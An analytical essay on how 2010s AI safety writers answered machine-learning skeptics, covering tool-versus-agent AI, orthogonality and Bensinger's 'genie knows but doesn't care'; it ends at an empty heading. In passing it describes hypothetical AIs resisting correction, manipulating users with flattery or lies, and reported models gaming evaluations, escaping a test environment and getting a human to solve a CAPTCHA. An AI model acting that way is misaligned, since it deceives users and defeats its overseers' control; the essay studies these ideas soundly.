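# How AI safety advocates answered machine learning skeptics in the 2010s, and which answers were overconfident

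## The dispute over AI risk in the 2010s and how to judge its arguments now

In the 2010s, AI researchers and a small group of AI safety writers argued in public over whether advanced AI could threaten humanity. Many prominent researchers said the danger was negligible or too remote to work on, or that the idea itself was confused. The safety writers answered these skeptics in blog posts, op-eds and talks, often by name and often with great certainty. AI has since changed enough to test some of their answers.

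### The two sides

The skeptics included Andrew Ng, who led research at the Chinese search company Baidu; Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook; Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence; the roboticist Rodney Brooks; Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University; and François Chollet, an engineer at Google. The psychologist Steven Pinker and other critics from outside the field took their side.

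Fewer people answered the skeptics, and most of them had little standing among AI researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Luke Muehlhauser, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and that was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, did have standing among AI researchers, as co-author of the field's standard textbook. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander also answered the skeptics.

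Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought a dispute among specialists and bloggers to public attention. He argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could drive humanity to extinction unless people first worked out how to manage its development. In *The Doomsday Invention*, the reporter Raffi Khatchadourian (2015) described how the book became a best-seller after Elon Musk promoted it on Twitter, Bill Gates recommended it and Stephen Hawking echoed its warning. Khatchadourian thought that Bostrom had brought the rigor of analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins of academic thought, and that the book was not deeply original.

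The AI of those years gave the skeptics some reason for doubt. Robots could barely open doors, as Khatchadourian noted. Speech and image recognition had improved quickly, a Google DeepMind program had learned to play old Atari games, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. But no program could write working software on request or hold a sensible conversation on any subject a user chose.

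The AI researcher Vincent Conitzer (2016), in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, explained his colleagues' wariness by the history of their field. Early successes had led to extravagant promises, and more than once funders had cut their support when the promises failed. Researchers who had fought to make their subject respectable avoided anything that sounded like hype. They had also seen milestones such as chess fall to special-purpose methods that helped with little else, and had come to conclude that the hard problems lay elsewhere. When Bostrom spoke at a major AI conference in Phoenix in 2016, Etzioni drew laughs by pointing out that the talk contained no data, though he granted that the problem allowed none. Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, doubted that machine intelligence would explode as Bostrom described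 and asked what experiments could test the idea. His question applies to the whole dispute, since most of the safety writers' claims concerned machines that nobody could yet build or study.

The dispute was ill-mannered. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) described the general obsession with superintelligence as "only getting bigger, and dumber", and the technologist Jaron Lanier told Khatchadourian that the worry was a form of religion. The argument ran mostly on blogs and in the popular press rather than in peer-reviewed journals, so in most of these exchanges no referee made either side define its terms or say how sure it was. A decade later, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, still found hardly any scholarly work that set out the skeptics' case rigorously.

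### Muehlhauser's list of replies

*Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (Muehlhauser, 2015) shows how safety writers saw their critics. Luke Muehlhauser, who had led MIRI until earlier that year, collected links to the replies he knew of that engaged a specific critic in some detail. He included only replies to critics who had published after *Superintelligence* came out. With later additions, the list has twenty entries, nine of them his own, and nearly every entry has one or two tags in brackets.

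Most of the tags name topics, such as "timelines" (seven entries) and "convergent instrumental goals" (three). Two tags instead name mistakes attributed to the critics. Six entries are tagged "malevolence confusion", including the replies to Ng, LeCun and Pinker. Three are tagged "consciousness confusion", one of them with a question mark and the words "Not sure". The safety writers thought critics showed malevolence confusion when they took the fear to be that machines would turn hateful, and consciousness confusion when they assumed that a machine without inner experience could not have dangerous aims.

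People did make both mistakes, but a critic can misdescribe a worry and still have a sound objection to it. In a remark preserved in the forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI is short for "unfriendly AI"), Ng compared work on keeping AI from "turning evil" to work on overpopulation on Mars. His point about timing would still need an answer if he had said "harmful" instead of "evil". Muehlhauser evidently recognized this, because he included "timelines" among the tags on his reply to Ng.

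The safety writers also didn't always agree with each other. When a reader commenting on the list proposed a post by Alexander, Muehlhauser left it off as too general and added that he didn't really agree with it.

### The concepts in dispute

A *utility function* is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is. Suppose the function of a delivery robot gives 10 to a parcel that arrives on time and 0 to a parcel that arrives late. To find the expected value of an action, multiply the number for each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

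expected value of action *a* = Σ P(outcome | *a*) × U(outcome)

A *fixed-goal maximizer* is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value under one utility function that never changes. Suppose its function assigns 10 to a punctual delivery and 0 to a late one. It will choose a main road with a 90 percent chance of punctual delivery, which has an expected value of 9, over a side street with a 70 percent chance, which has an expected value of 7. It will make the same choice if the main road runs past a school, because its utility function doesn't account for children. Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives a more drastic example, in which an AI trained to make humans smile might acquire a utility function that it could satisfy by tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

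Skeptics asked why such a machine would not see that its goal was stupid. Safety writers answered with the *orthogonality thesis*. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claimed that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could have almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a brilliant planner might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is about what is logically possible and does not assign a probability to any goal. Bostrom added in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent machine a chosen goal would be easy in practice.

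*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones. A machine built to calculate digits of pi and a machine built to count grains of sand would each get more done if they stayed switched on, gained more computers and kept the same goal. Bostrom hedged this thesis too. He wrote that "many" intelligent agents would be "likely" to pursue such sub-goals, and he listed situations in which an agent would change its own final goals, for instance so that others could trust it in a deal. Yudkowsky gave a starker version in a dispute with the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), arguing that a paperclip maximizer does not hate you, but "you're made out of atoms that it can use to make paperclips". This is a fair deduction about a paperclip maximizer, but it doesn't show how closely real systems would resemble one.

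A *seed AI* is a hypothetical early program that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people. The statistician I. J. Good described this sort of "intelligence explosion" in 1965 (Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) set out the stages. At first the program can only tidy its own code, about as well as a compiler (software that turns a programmer's text into machine instructions). Later it improves a few of its own components, though its programmers still do nearly all the important work. Each gain in general intelligence may then let it improve the same components again, and at some point its own contribution rivals the programmers'. Yudkowsky was careful about the early stages, warning that nobody could rely on exponential growth from an unintelligent core. He called self-improvement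 a consequence of seed AI, "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has since shifted. Cunningham quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who in 2026 distinguished a system that designs its own successor without help from a "more prosaic" version, in which AI tools make AI laboratories steadily more productive. A program that rewrites itself in isolation doesn't fit either description very well.

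Swoboda and colleagues show how these ideas combine into one argument. It is hard to specify exactly what people want from a machine. Whatever goal the machine ends up with, it will probably acquire sub-goals such as self-preservation. It may quickly improve itself to well beyond human level. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it will resist, and by then it will be able to outwit them. A skeptic could reject any of these steps, and different skeptics rejected different ones, which is one reason a single stock answer seldom worked for all of them.

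### How developers train today's models

The systems that developers went on to build are not much like a seed AI with a utility function in its code. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, today's general-purpose models learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions. In *pre-training*, developers use an enormous body of text to adjust billions of numbers inside a language model so that it predicts which words come next. The model learns a great deal about the world and about people this way, and it will reproduce the ugly parts of the text along with the rest.

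Developers then train the model further with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give answers scores that agree with those choices. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, only the difference between two scores matters, so people don't have to give consistent absolute scores. The developers then adjust the language model to raise the expected score of its answers. People can recognize a tactful answer, for example, without being able to define tact. The method is attractive because it can capture such intuitions, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), using a phrase from earlier work, describes as "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate".

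Answers in mathematics and programming can often be checked by something more reliable than opinion. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes replacing the reward model with a check on the answer. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 if it does not.

Nobody in this process writes down a function that ranks all outcomes as people would. The reward model is the nearest thing to one, but it learns its scores from examples, and it scores answers to prompts, whereas a utility function in the old sense would rank whole futures. Developers use the reward model to train the language model, but the trained language model need not use the reward model or have any goal that matches it.

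Hand-written descriptions of values have come back in another form, however. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a long prose account of the values and behavior the company intends for its model Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses such principles during training to criticize and revise its own answers, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the training after pre-training aims to make the model conform to the constitution's values. The document works only because the model has already learned from human text what words like "honest" mean, and programmers in the 2000s had no such model to work with.

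### Four questions for each reply

Judging a safety advocate's reply requires checking what the advocate literally claimed. For example, showing that an AI could have any goal does not show that the AI we build will have a goal we hate.

*How certain was it?* Saying that something "might" happen is a weaker claim than saying it "probably" will, and "will" alone is stronger still. Calling a critic's view a "confusion" also expresses certainty, because it leaves no room for the critic to be right.

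*Did the argument depend on an unstated assumption about how people would build AI?* Bostrom wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, than one with human-like values and dispositions. That is plausible if a programmer types the goal in, because a definition of pi is much shorter than a definition of human values. If the system starts by learning from human writing, it is far from obvious which would be easier. But not every safety writer assumed that goals would be typed in. The smiley-face machine got its goal from training, and *Superintelligence* discusses machines that learn values.

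*Has later evidence supported the claim, counted against it, or not yet tested it?* Many claims about machines far more intelligent than humans have not yet been tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and no system has yet done that. Related but weaker behavior has appeared. The same report found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. Such findings are relevant to the earlier claims but don't settle them.

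The advocates' answers can be judged false, untested or overstated, and these verdicts are easy to confuse. A claim is *false* if the evidence contradicts it as stated, and *untested* if the conditions it describes have not yet arisen. It is *overstated* if its author gave it more certainty or generality than the argument and evidence of the time could support. An overstated claim can still turn out true or false, or stay untested, because overstatement concerns the author's confidence at the time of writing.

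The same questions apply to a prediction made before the dispute. In 1993, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote, in a passage that Cunningham quotes, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." He added that the human era would end shortly afterwards. If "means" is a machine that outthinks people in every area, the prediction had failed by 2023. A defender could say that the chips and training methods of 2023 were the means, and that the machine was only a matter of time. On either reading, nothing known in 1993 justified such certainty about a date thirty years away, in a field where, by Conitzer's account, most researchers had dismissed the work behind deep learning until it began to produce results.

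Deep learning also shows the risk of *hindsight bias*, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overrate how predictable it was. In this dispute the bias can favor either side. AI has become powerful, and eminent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton now warn of catastrophe, so every argument the safety writers made can look wise. Language models learn human concepts from text, so earlier talk of goals typed in by programmers can look foolish, as if anyone should have foreseen such models. Conitzer's 2016 account of the field's recent successes includes games, speech and images but no language models. It is fairer to judge what writers said by what they could have known at the time.

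Arguments whose conclusions come true need the same care. Suppose a writer in 2014 argues that a machine could have any goal, so the first superintelligent machine will almost certainly be hostile to human life. If such a machine appears in 2040, the conclusion will have been right, but the argument will still be flawed because the writer gave no reason for going from "possible" to "almost certain".

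## Karnofsky and Etzioni: would advanced AI be a tool or an agent?

A fixed-goal maximizer chooses an action and then carries it out, which makes it an *agent*. Safety writers assumed in many of their arguments that advanced AI would work this way. Holden Karnofsky questioned that assumption in 2012.

Karnofsky was a funder and critic, not a machine learning researcher. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, and people kept asking GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute (later MIRI). In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why he would not recommend the institute. Unusually for a skeptic, he thought that reducing threats of human extinction was a promising cause. He also put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if anyone switched on an all-powerful agent, even one whose design a hundred of the world's best-qualified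 people had checked, though he admitted he had no tight argument for that number. He objected that the institute wanted to build this dangerous kind of machine and had ignored a safer kind.

### Karnofsky's map program and Etzioni's table

Karnofsky's example of the safer kind was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program plans routes far better than Karnofsky could, but nothing in its design would lead it to trick him into following them. He called such a program a *tool*. He had discussed the idea the year before with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who supported the institute, after the two spoke by phone. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited the transcript of that call.

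Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. A tool then shows the user that action, its likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. If programmers can write the calculation as a separate step, they can use it to build either one. IBM's Watson worked as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have worked as a tool by listing its candidate answers with a score for each.

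Safety writers had already discussed "oracle AI", a machine that only answers questions. They usually imagined it as an agent with its own aims that had to be locked in a box, whereas Karnofsky's tool would have no aims. He thought such a tool "ought to be our default picture" of advanced AI, because practically all existing software could run as a tool. He was less sure that intelligence always involves listing and scoring options before acting on any of them.

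Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theories, so security measures would be needed to stop them. This was a reasonable point about what the institute should do, but it left open whether developers would build agents.

Oren Etzioni (2017) made a related argument five years later in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology. He drew a table with intelligence on one side and autonomy on the other. Teenagers drinking on a Saturday night had high autonomy and low intelligence. AlphaGo had the reverse, because it played Go brilliantly but couldn't decide to play another game. Computer viruses aren't intelligent at all, but they can do great damage by copying themselves across the internet. Etzioni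 thought that people who feared intelligent weapons really feared autonomous ones, and that more intelligent weapons might spare civilians.

Etzioni called intelligence and autonomy "orthogonal notions", and the safety writers had little reason to dispute this. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals in much the same way. But the fact that intelligence and autonomy can be separated doesn't mean engineers will keep them separate. When he worried about weapons, Etzioni himself assumed that somebody might deliberately combine the two.

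### Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky had a fair complaint about the institute's earlier writing. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, an essay Karnofsky quoted, Yudkowsky had considered a machine that only answers questions and objected that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think". He argued that it would have to plan what to learn, pick its answers from an enormous number of possible ones, and improve its own code. Karnofsky found this vague and thought it failed to address the comparison with ordinary software. Supporters had also referred him to a paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who defined an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and acts in the world to achieve them, but that definition assumes that an AI would be an agent, which was the point in dispute. Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, read Karnofsky's draft and conceded that the institute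 had not addressed the tool argument "in clear argumentative writing".

Yudkowsky replied at length within months. His most important argument was that a system that only gives advice can have hidden dangers. It still has to choose what to tell the user, so its designers need some measure of good advice. Suppose they reward accurate predictions about cheap ways to end a disease. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, the system tells a patient that death is certain and near. The patient gives up and dies by suicide, so the disease is gone at no cost and the prediction has come true. If the designers reward good outcomes instead, the system may do best by telling the user a useful lie. If they reward the user's happiness, it may do best by recommending drugs.

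Yudkowsky said he was not calling any one of these failures certain, but he was much less guarded about the general case. He promised to point out the vague parts of any specification he was shown and, once they were precise enough, to show a neutral judge how the mathematics would go wrong. The examples gave good reason to distrust simple measures of advice, but he overstated his case because they could not support a promise about every design anyone might propose.

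Yudkowsky's argument about planning was stronger. Karnofsky had sketched, in a few lines of code, a tool that ran through all possible actions and reported the best. Yudkowsky pointed out that no program can do this for a hard problem, and that even a route planner needs shortcuts. His example was the Rubik's Cube. By his account, researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. He argued that a machine that planned better than humanity would have to do original research of that kind and write its own programs. Its users might then be unable to check its advice. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, they could not work out whether the protein would fold as promised.

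This was a good answer to Karnofsky's hope that a tool would be transparent, because a list of scores helps only if the user can tell whether the scores are right. But the answer doesn't show that a machine that can plan must also carry out its plans.

Yudkowsky's economic argument started from existing software. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, all without asking a human for permission. Most software runs this way because consulting a human usually takes too much time or effort, or adds too little, though people notice the programs that do consult them. Memory management is a weak example of agency, since the program acts without planning. But Yudkowsky also observed that AI programmers were more interested in building self-driving cars than in improving directions for human drivers. That preference is a much better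 guide to what they would do with powerful AI.

Yudkowsky also rejected the charge of neglect. He argued that pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not thought of tool AI as the obvious solution either, and that the institute could not answer everyone's favorite proposal. He added that its work would not be wasted if tools turned out to be best, because specialists would face similar problems inside either kind of machine. Both points are fair, but neither supports the older assumption that powerful AI must be an agent, and Yudkowsky didn't insist on it in his reply. He left open whether a planner that only gives advice might be the best solution, and he said it was unlikely but not impossible that people could build a superhuman planner that did not improve itself.

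### Gwern's case for agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, took the economic argument further with Amdahl's law, a rule about bottlenecks in computing. If a human reviewer takes up a share *h* of the time each decision takes, then speeding up everything else cannot make the process more than 1/*h* times as fast. With *h* at one half, even an infinitely fast trading program would only double the speed of the whole process. A firm that removed the reviewer would not have this limit.

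People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Gwern acknowledged that regulation or fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expected the pressure to adopt them to remain.

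Gwern's bolder claim was that tools would also be less intelligent. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiments to run. And since an agent can always decline to act, it can do at least as well as a tool, provided that it learns when acting doesn't help. This compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so it doesn't show which kind engineers will find first or which will be cheaper. Gwern also counted some things as agency that Karnofsky would not have worried about. One is *attention*, a method that gives more weight to the most relevant parts of a neural network's input. A map program could use attention and still only display routes.

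People could easily talk past each other on this subject, as Gwern and Etzioni's uses of AlphaGo show. Gwern used it to show that acting helps a system learn, because AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Etzioni used it to show that a system can be intelligent without being autonomous. Both were right, since a system can learn by acting inside a game and have no power to do anything outside it.

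The forum post *Tools want to become agents* offers a neater argument. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses the resources they control. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. The argument doesn't require the tool to want anything, but the tool does have to search a range of plans broad enough to include its own use, which a map program never does.

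### Drexler's bounded services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, offered the most developed alternative to the idea of a single powerful agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each with a limited task. A superhuman translation service might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its job would end when it had produced the translation. Some services would build other services, so AI could keep improving without any one system rewriting itself. Drexler still expected agents to exist, as products with bounded jobs.

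He used the orthogonality thesis to challenge the instrumental convergence thesis, which usually accompanies it. If almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, then a highly intelligent system can have a small goal with a deadline. Such a system has much less reason to seek resources or protect itself than one with plans for the indefinite future.

Drexler also had a partial answer to Yudkowsky's worry about manipulative advice. If advice that users ignore is worth nothing, a system rewarded for results has to maximize:

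expected result = P(user follows the advice) × value if followed

Suppose an honest plan is worth 10 and the user has a 50 percent chance of following it. A worse plan is worth 8, but flattering language raises the chance to 90 percent. The honest plan has an expected result of 5 and the flattering one 7.2, so a system scored on the expected result should flatter. Drexler proposed scoring advice only by its value if followed. The honest plan then scores 10 and the other 8, and the system gains nothing from persuasion. This removes one reason for the system to manipulate the user, but it doesn't help if the measure of value is wrong, as in the example of the patient. Drexler accepted that safety would still depend on how well the system assessed its options. He also warned that competition might favor systems whose advice was appealing rather than good.

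Drexler agreed that speed would push people to let AI control things like missile defense and trading, but he expected them to keep strategic decisions for themselves, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. One of his section titles is "AGI agents offer no compelling value" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with fully general abilities). The rest of the report is more cautious. He saw no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he thought people would probably build such agents unless someone actively prevented it, because so many wanted to.

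### From chatbots to agents

From 2020 to 2023 the most general AI systems looked more like tools than agents. OpenAI's GPT-3 continued whatever text a user typed in. ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly answered questions and drafted text, and a person decided what to do with the result. Karnofsky's picture fit the way people used these systems but fit their inner workings badly, because nobody had programmed them to list actions and score each one. When a chatbot explained its answer, it generated the explanation as it did any other text, so the explanation was not a record of the calculation.

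These systems also counted against Gwern's claim about intelligence. They got most of their general ability from predicting a fixed body of text, the sort of passive learning that Gwern had expected to fall behind. In a later addition to the essay, Gwern described being struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after such training. Reinforcement learning has since improved these systems a great deal, especially in mathematics and programming. The advantage Gwern expected did therefore appear, but only after passive learning had gone much further than the essay suggested.

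Giving advice turned out to have dangers, though milder ones than Yudkowsky described. Even Google Maps affects the world through the drivers who follow it, and Gwern notes that people in Los Angeles and elsewhere have accused it of making traffic worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards models for giving answers that appeal to people, much as Drexler feared. But the reward depends on how people rate an answer, not on what happens after they act on it, so it does little to encourage the elaborate schemes in Yudkowsky's examples.

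Companies then turned the chatbots into agents. To do this, a developer connects the model to software that can search the web, edit files or run programs. The model writes a command, and the software carries it out and returns the result as more text. This repeats until the model stops or a person interrupts it. Developers also train models to do long tasks this way. Karnofsky had pointed out that a programmer could replace the instruction to act with an instruction to display, but the opposite change was just as easy.

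METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress on such tasks with a *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about four minutes, and the best models of March 2025 at about an hour. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR needed harder ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

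The tasks are largely software tasks, and success half the time is a low standard for work that nobody checks. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14 and a half hours for 50 percent success but only about an hour for 80 percent. Even so, an employer who delegates a day's work to an agent saves much less if a person has to approve every step, which is the pressure that Yudkowsky and Gwern described.

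### Did powerful AI have to be an agent?

Yudkowsky and Gwern predicted that people would build agents because agents would be worth more than tools, since human involvement is slow and expensive. They were right about both the outcome and the reason. Their economic argument didn't depend on how programmers would create AI, so it still applied when AI shifted to systems that learn from text.

Drexler's forecast was less accurate. Companies found general agents well worth building, and they often use one general model where he expected many specialized systems. He was closer to right about what agents would do, since people mostly give them bounded tasks, and an agent can work on a task for many hours without having one fixed goal for the whole future. He also expected leaders to keep strategic decisions for themselves. That hasn't really been tested, because he had in mind systems far better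 at strategy than any person, and none exist yet.

The suggestion that a powerful system could hardly be anything but an agent was overstated. Yudkowsky's early remark about goals gave no good reason to rule out a broadly capable system that only answered questions, and Omohundro's definition gave no reason at all. Such systems existed within about a decade. A defender can say that Yudkowsky was talking about superintelligence, which GPT-4 was not. His claim about superintelligence would then be untested, but he still gave no good argument for it.

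Safety writers have since answered that chatbots were a passing stage. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that companies want agents because their customers do, and events have supported this. It also argues that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone wants this. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and a model that came up with a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots.

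The technical reason matters more for the old dispute because, if it is right, a company that wanted only a better adviser might get an agent by accident. Training on long tasks plausibly has this effect, since it rewards a model for getting around obstacles. But in both examples people had given the model a task and some way to act, so the examples show that an agent may use methods its developers didn't expect. The technical claim would have better support if developers trained a model only to answer questions and it began to pursue its own aims as its answers improved.

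## Loosemore, Brooks and Pinker: would a dangerous AI understand what people meant?

Safety writers told many stories in which an AI interpreted a request in a way that led to disaster. The psychologist Gary Marcus repeated one in the *New Yorker* in 2012, writing that an all-powerful computer told to maximize human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Several critics thought such stories were self-contradictory. They argued that a machine would have to understand people extremely well to overpower humanity, so it would also understand that people who ask for happiness don't mean a dopamine drip.

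### Three versions of the objection

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College, made the objection at the greatest length. He argued in an online article that a machine too confused to tell pleasure from a dopamine drip would be confused about most other subtle things, and so would never become powerful. "Dumb AIs, in other words, are not an existential threat," he wrote. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he then argued that such stories assumed a particular kind of AI, which he called Canonical Logical AI. It stores knowledge as logical statements with clear meanings and chooses actions by calculating their expected utility.

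Loosemore thought that the storytellers had also given this machine a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". It acts on its conclusions without ever checking whether its reasoning has gone wrong. But a superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its abstract concepts have blurry edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut long searches short when it runs out of time. When its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan resulted from a design error, the machine has to answer "I don't care" for the story to work. Loosemore could not see how a coherent system could know that it was fallible and still give that answer.

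Loosemore contrasted this machine with what he called swarm relaxation, in which many simple parts adjust to one another until together they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. The parts need not mean anything on their own, and one badly written goal is much less likely to ruin everything, because the system's behavior depends on a large amount of context. He pointed out that nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind, while about seven billion people were examples of the other kind.

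He went much further, claiming that even the worst-designed logical AI would notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself as a safe system, so that it would "never" become one of the monsters in the stories. That follows only if the machine would treat a conflict with its programmers' intentions as a fault to fix, which was the point in dispute.

Rodney Brooks thought that a program smart enough to "subvert human society" in pursuit of goals people had given it would have to understand the problems it was causing those people.

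Steven Pinker made his version of the argument in *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He called AI disaster stories "self-refuting" because they require engineers gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but makes elementary blunders about what people mean. He wrote that only a robot in a television comedy would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting the lamp. He argued that interpreting a speaker's intentions in context is part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to install it.

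Pinker had weakened this argument earlier in the same extract. He criticized people who feared robot conquerors for confusing intelligence with motivation, and wrote that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He was right, but the same distinction counts against his own complaint about misunderstanding, because a clever machine could know exactly what a speaker wants without wanting it too.

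### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

Rob Bensinger based his answer to Loosemore on the same distinction. In "The genie knows, but doesn't care", a September 2013 essay, he imagined asking a superintelligence to fulfill his values and ending up in a heap of ashes. The machine understood him and was able to obey, and nobody had made it hate him, but it had no goal of doing what he meant.

On this account, the machine has made no error that it could discover by checking its reasoning. It may predict its programmers' horror perfectly and learn about them from their protests, but it will change its plan only if its goal gives weight to what they intended. The errors Loosemore lists are all mistaken beliefs or faulty calculations, and a goal is neither.

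The obvious remedy is to give the machine the right goal by telling it to do what its programmers mean. Bensinger's answer depended on the seed AI, the early program that was supposed to rewrite itself until it became superintelligent. He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Programmers write the seed, not the superintelligence. The seed is still too simple to understand an instruction like "do what I mean".
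2. They must therefore turn the instruction into code, by writing down what counts as a person's meaning or which signs the program should look for.
3. They don't fully understand human meaning or human values themselves, so what they write will probably be somewhat wrong.
4. The seed improves itself according to these flawed criteria. As it gets smarter, it gets better at satisfying them.
5. Eventually it understands what its programmers really meant. By then it is pursuing something else, and nothing in its goals tells it to switch.

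The AI's understanding therefore comes too late to help. As Bensinger argued, programmers have to write the seed before there is a superintelligence they could ask how to write it.

He also doubted that meaning would be easier to program than values. "Meaning" might be ten thousand separate problems. A program might need a good account of human preferences before it could interpret human sentences, and ordinary concepts have no strict definitions to copy into code. He was careful to claim only that linguistic competence "isn't unambiguously the right target, and also isn't easy or solved".

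He was less careful about the consequences of a mistake. If one landmark on the programmers' road map to a friendly AI was "a bit off", he wrote, "we lose the world." He based this on the fragility of value, the claim that leaving a small part of human values out of an AI's goals would ruin nearly everything, but he didn't defend that claim. He also called friendliness "an all-or-nothing target". Both statements rule out a machine with slightly wrong goals that does some damage and lets people correct it.

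Bensinger's "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" does defeat the charge that the stories are self-contradictory. A machine could know what its makers' goal was without having that goal, so it could be brilliant and still do something they would hate. But this shows only that the genie might not care, which would have been a safer title. To conclude that it doesn't care, Bensinger also relied on the seed AI scenario, in which programmers had to settle the AI's goal before it could read.

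Loosemore also made a good point that the essay did not address. He had suggested code that would compare the machine's plans with what the programmers said they wanted. Yudkowsky had thought the same idea extremely good, but he worried that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that had to check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains before it checked. Yudkowsky's example works only if the check is one more quantity to maximize. If the machine must check before it acts, it could still phrase its question to get a yes, but that is a much smaller problem.

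### Russell's answer to Brooks

Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) replied that the program Brooks described was possible and "in fact, inevitable, given the way Brooks defines the issue". If the best plan for achieving the goals people set causes problems for people, the goals must have left out something people value. The machine may know that its plan will hurt them, but nothing in its goals makes that a reason to stop.

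The word "inevitable", quoted alone, makes Russell sound more certain than he was. He was describing what follows if the best plan harms people, and did not say that every advanced AI would have such a plan. In the same article he called the risks "neither minimal nor insuperable".

His deduction still has gaps. It applies only to a machine that carries out the optimal plan for a fixed objective. Russell called this the "standard model" of AI and wanted researchers to replace it, so the argument doesn't cover an AI built in some other way. A machine can also do harm when its goals leave nothing out. Suppose a delivery robot gains ten points for a punctual parcel and loses one for each pedestrian it injures. Its goals include the pedestrians but give them far too little weight.

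Russell and Brooks also disagreed about less than the exchange suggests. Brooks said that a program clever enough to subvert society would have to understand the harm it was doing. Russell allowed that it might, but denied that understanding the harm would stop it. They disagreed on this last point, and Brooks gave no reason in that statement to think that understanding would stop the program.

### When machines were expected to understand English

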